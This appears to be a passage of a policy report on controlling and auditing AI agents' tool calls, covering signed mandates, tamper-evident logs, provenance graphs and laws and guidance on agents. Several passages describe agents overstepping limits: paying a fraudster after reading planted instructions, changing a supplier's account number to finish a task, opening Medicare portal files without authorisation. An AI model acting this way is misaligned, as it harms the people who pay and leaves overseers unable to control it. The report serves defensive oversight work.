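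The wholesaler's mandate for a payment run could work as follows.

1. On Monday, the head of accounts signs a mandate that lets the agent pay supplier invoices until Friday. Payments up to €5,000 go ahead and larger ones wait for a person.
2. When the agent proposes a payment, the proxy verifies the signature and permits, refuses or escalates the call under the mandate's terms.
3. It writes a record with the call, the exact version of the mandate, the result of each check and the decision, and adds it to the hash chain.
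4. At intervals, it combines a batch of records into a single hash, and an outside service adds a timestamp to it.

The signature in the first step is Mandato's main addition to the hash chain. In the wholesaler's ordinary policy, the €5,000 limit is a line in a file that any developer may have written. Under a signed mandate, the trail also contains evidence of who decided that smaller payments could go ahead unattended. Racioppi also allows the principal to approve an action afterwards, which adds a new record and leaves the original refusal or escalation in the log.

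Racioppi's system is still under construction, so the paper sets targets and reports no measurements. For 95% of permitted calls, the proxy should add no more than 5% of a tool's typical running time. Every call that reaches a tool should have a record, even if the proxy restarts or the decision service fails. Racioppi also plans to measure how long an outsider needs to verify a million records.

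Results from similar systems suggest that recording will be fast enough. The recorder by Bindschaedler and colleagues took a median of about 48 microseconds per event, so recording 400 calls a day would take about 0.02 seconds in total. *AuditWeave* (2026), which tests a comparable log for auditors, reports about 44,600 chained records a second on one processor core. Neither figure includes Mandato's signature checks or the time a payment waits for a person.

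Mandato has limits that measurements will not remove. An operator can suppress a record before the next timestamp, and a call can meet every condition in a mandate and still be a bad idea. Racioppi also presents the legal reading of mandates as a proposal that scholars and courts have not yet tested.

### From a sequence to a graph

A log lists events in order, but an earlier event did not necessarily cause a later one. The agent may have read 30 emails before it paid invoice 2304, and perhaps only one of them influenced the payment. A provenance graph records how events are connected. Its nodes are people, agents, documents and actions, and its links show which action used which document and who acted for whom.

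PROV, a standard vocabulary for such graphs from the web standards body W3C, has a relation called "actedOnBehalfOf". An investigator can follow it from the payment sub-agent to the main agent and then to the head of accounts. The investigator can also follow the data links from the payment back to the account number, the clerk's confirmation, and the fraudster's email, or start from the email and find every other payment that relied on an account number from it.

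*PROV-AGENT* (2025) applies the idea to 3D printing at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, where an agent's decision about one layer affects the next. Investigators can then trace a wrong result through the earlier decisions to the prompt or data behind them. Recording the links while the agent works is best. *AgentTrails* (2026) reconstructs them afterwards from ordinary logs, but describes the work as preliminary and notes that no benchmark exists for judging whether the resulting graphs are correct.

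The links between actions and text are the least certain part of any graph, because software can record what the model had read but not which parts of it influenced the action. *HANSARD* (2026), a proposed architecture for investigating multi-agent systems, narrows down the possible links partly by comparing the texts. It stores an agent's explanation of its reasoning as a document but does not treat it as proof of what caused the action. If a deceived agent explains that it chose an account because the supplier had confirmed it, the graph records only that the agent gave this explanation.

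### Finding, tracing and repairing a bad action

An audit log can flag some harmful requests that are hard to block. Nguyen and Husain (2026), in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, tested security controls for agents that work across organisations. In one scenario, a single request collected private data from two university offices to build a combined profile. They did not block it because a legitimate request could look identical. Instead, their log flags any request that reads private data from two or more offices for a person to review. Legitimate requests also trigger the flag, so the reviewer's workload depends on how often offices share data.

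An unauthorised action recorded in an audit trail goes undetected until someone checks the records. OpenAI had the records of its agent's visit to the Medicare portal but didn't tell Services Australia until nearly three months later.

Once someone has found a bad action, the trail helps to establish how it happened, even if some records are missing. Tallam wants every record to make sense on its own and to point to the records before and after it. Suppose record 5118 is missing, but the records around it show that the payment sub-agent held a token for invoice 2304 only. The wholesaler doesn't know what the sub-agent did, but it can rule out a payment on any other invoice, provided the payment service enforced the token. An investigator should not take the missing record as proof that nothing happened.

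Investigators also need to decide how closely an action followed from someone's instruction. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a forensic study of OpenClaw, sorts actions into four classes: directly instructed, derived from an ambiguous instruction, started by the agent itself, and indeterminate. The €7,400 payment falls into the first class. When the agent changed the cleaning company's account number so that it could pay every invoice by Friday, its action fell between the second and third. An action in the second class may call for a clearer instruction, and one in the third for tighter limits on the agent.

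A reliable audit trail can deter people who expect to be identified. An employee who knows that the log records each request and who made it has a reason not to ask an agent to delete evidence. The trail is much less likely to deter a fraudster who writes from abroad under a false name.

The shelving supplier can use the record to show that the payment went to an account it does not own and that the wholesaler still owes it €7,400. The wholesaler can give its bank the transfer reference and the destination account, which the bank needs to have any chance of recovering the money. The wholesaler can also correct the procedure for confirming accounts, instead of switching off an agent that followed its rules.

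### What a valid record leaves open

An audit trail does not stop unauthorised actions. By the time a payment is recorded, the bank may have sent the money, and only the enforcement point or an approval gate could have prevented that. Even a complete and unaltered trail proves less than it may appear to.

| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A valid signature | Someone used the signing key | Whether the key's owner used it, and what that person intended |
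| An unbroken chain that matches an anchor | Nobody changed these records after the anchor | Whether the records were true, and whether every action has one |
| An approval | Someone accepted this exact call under the approver's login | Whether that person read and understood it |
| A list of inputs | The agent had received this text | Whether the text changed what the agent did |

Surapani and colleagues separate proof that someone used a key from proof that a person intended the result. Signatures can reliably provide the first, as long as nobody has stolen the key, but proving intent remains an open problem. For example, the head of accounts may sign a mandate to pay all of this week's invoices, and the agent may then pay the cleaning company's former owner. The signature proves that the key holder allowed payments of this kind, but not that the head of accounts wanted this one, because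 it doesn't cover how the model interpreted the mandate.

Surapani and colleagues conclude that more cryptography will not close this gap. One option is to ask a person to approve each consequential action, which brings back the problem of careless approval. The other is to prove mathematically that an action must fall within the original instruction, which is hard when the instruction is an ordinary sentence.

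Records can also be accurate but misleading. The packaging fraud, for example, would have left records that look legitimate in every field except the one for inputs, which many logs don't have.

Other actions never reach the log. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners point out that tools may operate outside the part of the system that a company monitors. If the wholesaler's VAT tool sends supplier names to another service, the trail records the agent's call to the tool but not what the tool did next. Bindschaedler and colleagues do not promise a complete record, because their recorder can protect only the events that reach it. Mandato narrows the gap by having tool servers accept connections only from the proxy, so the agent cannot call them directly, but this still does not cover what happens inside a server.

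### Valid credentials and no known task

Surapani and colleagues use the term "attribution gap" for calls that carry a valid credential but that nobody can trace to a task a person authorised. They consider such calls more dangerous than calls with no credential, because every formal check passes.

The gap often begins with how companies identify their agents. According to Infosecurity Magazine's opinion article, actions become difficult to attribute when agents use shared service accounts or borrow a user's token. If three agents at the wholesaler use one account called "finance-bot", the bank's records cannot show which of them made a payment. If an agent uses the head of accounts' login, its payments appear to be that person's.

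A log with strong cryptography can have the same gap. Each entry in Nguyen and Husain's system identifies the agent and the model, and the organisation signs it. But the log does not yet record who delegated the work to whom, so it can be good evidence of which agent made a payment without showing whose task the payment served.

In a survey conducted in September and October 2025 by the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry body, only 28% of organisations could reliably trace their agents' actions to a human or system in all environments. This is the usual figure for the size of the problem. Surapani and colleagues cite it as the share that can trace actions to a human sponsor, but that condition is stricter, so the share that can identify a person may be below 28%.

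The survey had 285 responses from IT and security professionals. Strata Identity, which sells identity management software, paid for it and helped write the questions, so it stood to gain from a bad result. The phrase "across all environments" also excludes companies that can trace most of their agents but not all. The figure is better evidence that the problem is common than of its exact size.

Other answers in the survey suggest likely causes. Only 21% of organisations kept a real-time register of their agents, and 44% used or planned to use static API keys, fixed codes that grant access to anyone who presents them. A later survey in the Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) found that 68% of organisations could not clearly tell agents' activity from people's.

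A company can test its own audit trail without waiting for a better survey. The Infosecurity Magazine article suggests choosing one agent and one consequential action from last week, then reconstructing the action using only existing records. The wholesaler should be able to establish which agent acted, what it was allowed to do, why the call went ahead, what the agent had read and how each step led to the next. A written logging policy does not prove that the system recorded this particular action.

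### How much to keep

The structured records are small. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured about 512 bytes per record, so the wholesaler's 400 calls would produce roughly 0.2 megabytes a day. Most of the volume comes from the other material logged with them, such as full emails, attachments, search results and the text the model generates between calls. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that much of this material is repetitive or irrelevant to oversight, which makes the important events harder to find.

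Surapani and colleagues suggest keeping full provenance for high-risk actions and a summary for the rest. The wholesaler could store every input behind a payment or an account change, but only the time and file name when the agent reads a delivery note. However, an action's importance may become clear only later. A delivery note that seemed routine on Monday may contain the planted text that led to a payment on Wednesday.

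Privacy is a reason to store less in an audit trail. A complete trail may contain bank details, personal messages and access tokens, which makes it an attractive target for the attackers it should help to catch. Several systems therefore keep sensitive content out of the chain and store only its hash there. Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt the content of each event with its own key, so an auditor investigating three events out of a thousand can receive the keys to those three and be unable to read the rest.

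However, a hash may not hide an invoice amount, because there are few enough plausible amounts that someone could hash each one until it matches. Adding a long random value to the amount before hashing prevents this, as long as that value stays secret. If the wholesaler has deleted the supplier's email, its hash can confirm that a copy from elsewhere is genuine, but nobody can recover the message from the hash.

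Deleting personal data does not have to break the chain. In aiAuthZ, the hashes cover a digest of the content and the decision, not the encrypted content itself. When a retention period ends, the system clears the content, marks the record and adds a new record of the deletion. An auditor can still verify that a decision took place and what its outcome was. The wholesaler should delay the deletion while a dispute is open, because the shelving supplier may need the content.

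### Records in several companies

Several companies hold part of the evidence about invoice 2304. The wholesaler has records of the task and the approval, its email provider has the message about the new account, and the bank has a record of the transfer. If an outside firm runs the payment tool, that firm has a log too. Each company may record the events correctly and still be unable to explain the payment from its own records.

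Surapani and colleagues identify three difficulties in combining such records. The companies use different formats and identifiers, and their clocks may disagree. An intermediate agent may pass on a request without the task and limits that came with it. One company may have deleted its log by the time another discovers the problem. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a similar failure within a single system, where separate agents plan, retrieve information and approve payments. When a payment goes wrong, fragmented logs make it hard to find the decision that caused it.

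A shared reference solves part of this problem. The wholesaler could give each task a number and send it with every call, so that its own record, the tool provider's log and the bank's payment reference all contain it. Bindschaedler and colleagues use a stronger link between agents' records. The receiving agent's record includes the hash of the sender's record and the scope of the authority it received, so neither company can later substitute a different request without causing a mismatch.

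Outside anchors let a neutral party check such records without trusting either company, but the neutral party still has to obtain the records. If the wholesaler's payment provider goes out of business or refuses to cooperate, an anchored hash remains available, but the record it was computed from may not. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore want a separate agreement on storage and disclosure. The wholesaler's contract with the provider would need to specify which records each side keeps, for how long, and how quickly each must produce them when a supplier reports a missing payment.

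## What laws and official guidance require, and why

A contract about records protects only the companies that sign it. A supplier, a patient or an investor can lose money or privacy when someone else's agent oversteps its authority, despite having no say in that agent's controls. Some laws therefore require organisations to limit what their automated systems can do and to keep evidence of those limits. Many of these laws are older than AI agents. Most official documents specifically about agents are guidance, which carries no penalty of its own.

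### The argument for documented controls

The case for such duties has four steps.

1. Nobody can guarantee that a model will follow its instructions, so the limits on an agent's actions have to sit outside the model.
2. People outside the company cannot see whether those limits worked, so the company has to keep evidence.
3. With that evidence, a court, a regulator or a customer can hold someone responsible for a failure.
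4. A company that expects to answer for its failures has a reason to keep the limits working.

The evidence for the first step is strong. Adaptive attackers have broken most published defences, and agents have overstepped their tasks with no attacker involved. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies also warn that agents may bypass system-level instructions to reach their objectives. External controls can also fail, since someone may write the wrong rule or leave a route uncovered. But an auditor can read a rule that refuses payments to unconfirmed accounts and test it with a false account number, and the result will not depend on how a fraudster words an email. Still, the first step hardly justifies an elaborate control against a small risk, such as an agent misfiling a delivery note.

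Holding a company responsible does not always require evidence of what its agent did. If the shelving supplier's €7,400 never arrives, the supplier can demand payment without knowing anything about the agent, because the wholesaler owes the money whatever went wrong internally. A law could extend this principle and make companies pay for any harm their agents cause, leaving them free to choose their own precautions. That would work only where victims notice the harm. Services Australia learned that an agent had opened files on its Medicare portal only because OpenAI emailed it 83 days later. Compensation also comes after the damage, so a regulator that wants to prevent damage has to examine the controls beforehand.

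The third step depends partly on the law, because a record does not by itself make anyone responsible. A log may show that the agent paid the wrong account, but a statute or contract must determine whether the wholesaler, the tool's developer or the bank bears the loss. The agencies advise organisations to define legal accountability and ownership of risk in their policies.

Whether responsibility changes a company's behaviour depends on the sums involved. Suppose controls cost *c* a year and reduce the yearly chance of a loss *L* to other people by *d*. If the company would have to bear that loss with probability *q*, the controls pay for themselves when

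*q* × *d* × *L* > *c*

Suppose controls costing €6,000 a year would cut the yearly probability of a €100,000 loss by ten percentage points. If victims could make the company pay in 40% of cases, the controls would save it €4,000 a year on average, less than they cost. At 80%, they would save it €8,000. Good records tend to raise this percentage, *q*, because they help victims prove their case. But the company keeps those records, so if it considers only its own costs, it may prefer to keep poor ones. This is a good reason to make record-keeping a legal duty.

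The argument is therefore strongest where an agent can harm people who would struggle to notice or prove the harm. It is not a reason to choose any particular technical design.

### When an agent is high-risk under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act regulates most systems according to their use and has no separate category for agents. Its detailed rules on logs and human oversight apply to high-risk systems. Under Article 6, a system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, for which EU product-safety law requires an assessment by an outside body. A system is also high-risk if its intended use is listed in Annex III, which, according to the National Law Review, includes employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure.

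A system with a listed use can still fall outside the category if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. This exception never applies to a system that profiles people.

| Job that a company gives an agent | Probable status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Paying suppliers' invoices | Not high-risk | Annex III does not list it |
| Ranking job applicants | High-risk | Employment is a listed use, and ranking people involves profiling |
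| Assessing whether a private customer can repay a loan | High-risk | Credit assessment is a listed use |
| Controlling a safety function in a machine | High-risk if the machine needs outside assessment | EU product-safety law |

The wholesaler's agent can send thousands of euros to a fraudster and still fall outside the high-risk rules, because Annex III covers threats to people's safety and rights, not ordinary business losses. But if the wholesaler bought a general-purpose agent for office tasks and then used it to rank job applicants, the agent would become high-risk and Article 25 would treat the wholesaler as its provider. A provider has heavier duties than a deployer, which only uses the system.

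It remains uncertain whether borderline systems count as high-risk. The law firm Paul, Weiss reports that the European Commission issued draft guidelines on classifying high-risk systems at about the time the EU amended the Act in July 2026.

### Logs and oversight in the AI Act

Five articles bear most directly on what a high-risk agent may do and what evidence it leaves.

| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires |
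|---|---|---|
| 9 | Provider | Identify foreseeable risks, including foreseeable misuse, take measures against them and test the system, throughout its life |
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can record events automatically |
| 14 | Provider | Design the system so that people can understand, override and stop it, and stay alert to automation bias |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months |
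| 26 | Deployer | Follow the instructions for use, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months |

None of these articles requires an enforcement point that checks every tool call. Article 9 comes closest, because injected instructions are now a foreseeable risk and a provider must adopt suitable measures against them. Providers might disagree on whether this requires a check outside the model or only training and an input filter.

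Article 12 requires logs that help to identify risks and monitor the system in use, but the Act specifies minimum contents only for certain biometric systems. An agent that ranks applicants might log every tool call but omit the text that influenced the ranking. Whether such a log is adequate would depend on the system's purpose, and no court has settled the question.

The Act sets different retention periods for logs and technical documentation. Article 19, as reproduced on the website artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers to keep logs for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* page gives the same minimum for deployers. Article 18 requires providers to keep technical documentation, which describes how they designed and tested the system, for ten years.

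Suppose a provider puts a hiring agent on the market on 1 March 2028.

- A log entry from that day: the provider must keep it until at least 1 September 2028.
- The technical documentation: the provider must keep it until 1 March 2038.

In 2030, an investigator might therefore know exactly how the agent was supposed to work but have no record of how it treated a particular applicant. A careful deployer would keep logs for as long as an applicant can bring a claim, unless data protection law requires deleting them earlier.

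Both duties cover only logs under the party's own control, so they don't cover logs controlled by others who run the agent's tools. Article 25 requires a written agreement between the provider and the suppliers of its tools, but it exempts tools published under a free and open-source licence. This exemption could apply to many of the MCP servers on GitHub.

Banks and other financial institutions keep their logs as part of their records under financial services law. A bank that follows that law's rules on internal governance automatically meets the monitoring duty in Article 26.

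### The dates after the 2026 Omnibus

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, postponed the high-risk duties. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before many of them would have applied.

| High-risk system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems with a use listed in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
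| Systems in products under EU safety law | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

In December 2026, a company that uses an agent to rank applicants does not yet have to follow the articles on logs and oversight. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the changes, objects to the summary that the EU "delayed" the Act, because the amendment did not change any duty already in force and added two new prohibitions. Still, the delay means waiting at least another year to see how the rules on logs work in practice.

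### US rules for brokers and hospitals

Some American rules already bind organisations that use agents, although their authors had people and conventional software in mind.

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) oversees US brokerage firms. Its Rule 3110 requires each firm to supervise its staff through a system "reasonably designed" to achieve compliance with securities law, and to put its procedures in writing. A qualified supervisor must review the firm's securities transactions and leave written evidence of the review. An employee who trades through an AI agent remains subject to this supervision, so the firm must be able to find out what the agent did on the employee's behalf.

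Rule 15c3-5 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) comes much closer to requiring an enforcement point. It applies to brokers with direct access to a stock exchange. Before an order reaches the exchange, the broker's controls must block it if it would exceed preset credit or capital limits, if its price or size looks wrong, or if it seems to duplicate another order. The credit and capital limits apply to totals, so the controls must catch a series of orders that together exceed a limit, even if each order is small enough on its own, like the five payments of €4,900.

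The broker must keep these controls under its direct and exclusive control, with narrow exceptions. It must review them regularly, and its chief executive must certify them every year. It must also keep a written description of them until three years after it stops using them. The rule suits agents well because it applies whether a person, a fixed program or a model proposed the order.

The SEC has penalised a firm under this rule for faulty trading software, though not for an AI agent. On 1 August 2012, a program at the brokerage Knight Capital sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders. Before the market opened that day, Knight's computers had sent staff 97 emails that pointed to the fault, but nobody acted on them. The firm lost over $460 million. In 2013 it agreed to pay a $12 million penalty, after the SEC found that it lacked adequate controls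 on orders leaving its systems.

Hospitals and health insurers have a more general duty under the security rule of the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), which requires them to "record and examine activity" in systems that contain electronic health information and to give every user a unique identifier. An agent that works under a nurse's login defeats the purpose of the identifier. Organisations must keep their security policies and other required documentation for six years, but this requirement does not automatically cover raw activity logs, for which the rule sets no separate period.

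The requirement to "examine" activity contributed to a 2017 settlement in which Memorial Healthcare System in Florida agreed to pay $5.5 million. Someone had used the login of a former employee of an affiliated doctor's office to reach patient records every day for a year, affecting about 80,000 people. The hospital group had written policies on access but did not regularly review the records of who was using its systems. An agent with an old but valid credential could go unnoticed in the same way.

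### California's bar on the autonomy defence

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, covers responsibility for harm and does not set technical controls. In a civil case over harm that AI allegedly caused, a defendant who developed, modified or used the system may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. If a Californian company's agent paid the wrong supplier or cancelled a stranger's booking, the company could not defend itself by claiming that the agent had made its own decision.

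AB 316 does not make the company liable in every case. The claimant still has to establish a legal basis for the claim, and the defendant can argue that something else caused the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that others share the blame. The law doesn't require a log either, but it gives careful companies a reason to keep one. A company that can no longer blame the agent's autonomy may need to show that it set sensible limits and that they were working when the harm occurred. Records that show this help the company defend itself, so it has less incentive to keep poor ones.

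### The six agencies' guidance

The most detailed official advice on agents is the May 2026 guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It is not binding and carries a disclaimer that it should not be treated as legal advice.

The agencies recommend that a central component verify the agent's identity and permissions for every request. Each agent should have its own cryptographic identity, and its credentials should expire when the job is complete. An agent should not be able to change its own privileges, or to pass on work without a recorded chain of permissions and an expiry time.

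The people who design or operate the system should decide which actions need human approval, and the agent should have no say. The agencies want a human to approve high-impact actions in advance, and suggest approval by several agents for actions with moderate stakes. That suggestion looks weak if the agents run on similar models, since Dziemian and colleagues found that attacks often carry over from one model to another.

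The agencies also want comprehensive logs of tool calls, privilege changes, decisions and the agent's internal reasoning. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave the reasoning out of their recorder, but it can help an investigator work out where to look. A company could therefore keep the reasoning in a separate store for a short time and retain the record of actions for longer.

The agencies' strictest recommendation is that organisations use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive work. They also advise organisations to value reversibility above efficiency until standards mature. On a plain reading, the wholesaler should not yet let an agent transfer money. Yet the guidance also describes controls for high-impact actions, so the agencies evidently expect some organisations to let agents take such actions. The wholesaler could follow the stricter advice by having the agent prepare payments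 and a clerk release them.

### NIST's project on agent identity

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has so far raised more questions about authorising AI agents than it has answered. In its February 2026 concept paper, Booth and colleagues ask how an agent can prove its authority for a specific action, how to tie that action to a person's authorisation, and how to log actions and intent so that nobody can alter the record unnoticed. The paper proposes a project and sets no requirements.

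Comments on the paper closed on 2 April. It drew over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, an Identiverse conference session on the results. By November, the project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, listed a summary of the comments and an online resource hub. "SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", which the page now uses in place of "AI". NCCoE, the NIST centre that runs the project, still accepts feedback but has not published its main planned product, a practice guide.

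NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post by two of the paper's authors, draws on the comments and gives a better idea of where the project is heading. It advises companies to give each agent its own identifier and credentials, bound to the person or system that operates it, and warns against permanent access keys and broad permissions. It also compares an agent that constantly asks for permission with attackers who flood a phone with login prompts until the owner accepts one.

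The post also describes a risk that approval rules may not cover. MCP lets a server request more information from the user during a task. The server could request a password, which would let the agent impersonate the user.

The planned project covers agents inside a company that controls both the agents and the systems they use. It leaves agents from untrusted outside sources for later. The wholesaler could use the eventual guide for its own agent, but its bank would get less help with customers' agents.

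### Singapore's framework

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. The voluntary framework covers four areas: limiting risks before deployment, keeping people meaningfully accountable, adding technical controls, and preparing users for their own responsibilities. It advises companies to restrict the tools and data an agent can access, define when a person must approve an action, test agents before launch, and monitor them afterwards.

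Its approach to approval is more realistic than simply requiring a human in the loop, because it recognises automation bias and asks companies to check whether human oversight works. The wholesaler's false payment requests would be one way to check this.

### The Financial Conduct Authority's findings

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises banks, insurers and other financial firms. On 19 October 2026 it published *AI in financial services* (2026), a collection of good and poor practice from its work with firms. The collection includes 20 case studies and creates no new requirements, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026). The FCA cannot penalise a bank merely for departing from an example, but it can act if the bank breaches the binding rules behind the examples, such as its existing duties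 on governance or outsourcing.

National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* describes firms that deployed AI tools before they had clear governance, so staff had no established way to escalate problems. Some had no formal process for testing and approving a use of AI, which left gaps in their audit records. Others accepted vendors' assurances without testing them, although a firm remains accountable for AI services it outsources.

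The FCA wants human oversight to be meaningful, not a box-ticking exercise, and warns against relying too heavily on a person to catch bad results. According to Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026), a firm that does so should consider changing the AI system or how it is used. This advice fits the evidence on tired reviewers.

An earlier FCA review of cyber resilience was more relevant to tool calls. Regulation Tomorrow (2026) reports that the review's examples of useful guardrails included limits on a model's permissions, human approval for higher-risk actions and controls on access to sensitive systems. The review introduced no new rules either.

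### Newer steps on agents and payments

The FCA went further on agents in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), a web page that it published on 23 November and plans to update. According to The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms*, the FCA expects firms whose customers use agents to work out how to tell that they are dealing with an agent, which consents the customer has given, what the agent may do, and how the customer can get help if something goes wrong. It also expects them to consider whether to accept payments that an agent has instructed, and what liability they would take on.

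These points address a gap in the wholesaler's case, where the bank saw a valid credential but knew nothing about the task. A bank that asked whether an agent was acting, and within what limits, could refuse a payment outside those limits. For now, the FCA is asking firms to consider these points and has not prescribed a format for the consent.

In the FCA's material, "authorisation" usually means a firm's permission to carry on regulated business. A technology company whose agent arranges loans may need this authorisation even if its customer approved every tool call.

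The FCA also plans a framework for agentic finance that would cover agent identity, delegated authority, execution and accountability. In the speech that announced the October findings, it said that firms' incident reports must include significant AI failures and near-misses, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms*. This could make records of refused calls more important, because when an enforcement point blocks a payment to a fraudster, no money is lost and the log is the only record of the near-miss.

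Many firms will need such rules soon. In a survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, 80% of the 105 firms that answered the full questionnaire had deployed agents. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) notes that most of these agents supported decisions that people made and carried out, and that the results describe only the firms that took part.

| Non-binding source | Authorisation | Approval | Logs |
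|---|---|---|---|
| Six cyber agencies | Check every request centrally | A person approves high-impact actions | Record actions, decisions and reasoning |
| NIST project | Own identity and narrow, short-lived credentials for each agent | Avoid requests so frequent that people stop reading them | Tie each action to a person's authorisation |
| Singapore | Limit tools and data in advance | Set approval points and check that oversight works | Monitor agents after launch |
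| FCA | Limit permissions; establish what a customer's agent may do | Meaningful oversight with clear triggers for escalation | Close gaps in auditability; report near-misses |

### Enforcement so far

As of December 2026, no regulator appears to have publicly penalised a company because its AI agent made an unauthorised tool call or left an inadequate audit trail. No such case could yet exist under the AI Act's high-risk articles. The FCA has said it will use its powers against companies that offer regulated services without permission, but that concerns the company's licence, not an agent's individual actions.

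Knight Capital and Memorial Healthcare System are the closest precedents. In both cases, a regulator acted because controls had failed in operation. Both organisations already had information that could have revealed the problem. A company cannot tell from either case how much checking a regulator would expect for a system that interprets its instructions anew each time.

### Outcomes without designs

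Much of this law specifies a result and leaves the method open. FINRA expects supervision to be "reasonably designed", the AI Act requires logs that suit a system's purpose, and the FCA expects proportionate controls. Companies can reasonably complain that they won't know whether a design is good enough until a regulator objects to it.

The usual defence is that technology changes faster than law. A rule requiring OAuth scopes for every agent would have locked in a mechanism that does not distinguish between individual payments. As practice develops, the FCA can revise its examples much more easily than a legislature can amend a statute.

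Rule 15c3-5 suggests a better compromise. It fixes where and when the check takes place and who controls it, but lets the broker choose the thresholds. A similar rule for agents could require a check outside the model before any payment, without naming a product or a protocol. This would suit payments better than most other tasks, because a payment has an amount, a recipient and a limit that software can compare. Such a rule would be much harder to write for an agent that negotiates with suppliers by email.

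### Paper compliance

A more damaging objection is that companies may produce documents instead of securing their systems. A policy can require human approval while the approver accepts everything, and a risk assessment can describe an enforcement point that a sub-agent bypasses. Documents also cost less than working controls, so a company that expects inspectors to read only the documents has little reason to pay for the controls. Writing the documents may even take staff away from maintaining the controls.

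Written policies don't always prevent unauthorised access. Memorial Healthcare System had policies on access, yet an intruder used an old login every day. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, observes that companies preparing for Article 26 often point to an organisational chart as proof of human oversight. It argues that real evidence is a named reviewer with the authority to decide, a defined trigger for intervention, an escalation route, and a record of what happened when the system behaved abnormally.

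That reply is partly right, because records of operation are harder to fake than statements of intent. An inspector could ask the wholesaler for a record of last month's refused calls, or submit a harmless test payment and see whether the software refuses it. But such inspections take time and skill, and a regulator responsible for thousands of firms can carry out few of them. Little evidence yet shows whether documentation duties reduce unauthorised actions by agents, so the case for these duties rests on reasoning and on experience with older systems.

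### One application and one transaction

Older audit rules tend to be designed for cases where a person carries out one transaction in one application, and that application's log is enough to show what happened. An agent may read a patient's appointment in one system and a bill in another, then send a message through a third. Each system's log can satisfy HIPAA's audit rule, yet there may be no way to connect the three entries to the request that prompted them.

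Authorisation has the same weakness. Booth and colleagues ask how to judge the sensitivity of data that an agent has combined, and whether a user who is allowed to see each source is also allowed to see the combined answer. These questions are in effect an official acknowledgement that existing standards do not answer them.

Legal requirements can cover more than a single transaction. Rule 15c3-5 already requires limits on totals across transactions, and HIPAA's wording is broad enough to let a hospital examine activity across several systems together. But each company's legal duties usually cover only its own systems and logs, so a task number shared between companies would have to come from contracts or a technical standard.

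### The cost to small deployers

A bank can assign a team to agent governance, whereas at a wholesaler the job probably falls to whoever looks after the computers. Most of the cost is staff time, because storage is cheap. Six months of the wholesaler's structured records would fill less than 40 megabytes. Reviewing 5% of its agent's calls would take about 42 hours a year, and someone would still have to write the policy, investigate refusals and keep the list of confirmed accounts up to date.

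Legislators have reduced this burden in several ways. The wholesaler's invoice agent falls outside the AI Act's high-risk rules. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* notes that the Omnibus eased requirements for some types of business. The Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaches of the high-risk duties. For small and medium-sized companies the lower figure is the maximum, so one with a turnover of €20 million would face at most €600,000. The FCA likewise accepts that smaller firms can govern AI with fewer, well-chosen controls.

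Proportionate rules do not make a small company's agent any less dangerous, though. A fraudster can take €24,500 from a wholesaler as easily as from a bank, and the wholesaler may find the loss harder to absorb. Shifting part of the work to agent vendors makes more sense, because they can build checks on each call, separate identities and protected logs once for all their customers. Small customers can't easily test a vendor's claims, so someone else would need to, such as an independent auditor whose report every customer can read. The wholesaler would still have to supply the facts no vendor knows, including which accounts its staff have confirmed and who may approve a payment above €5,000.
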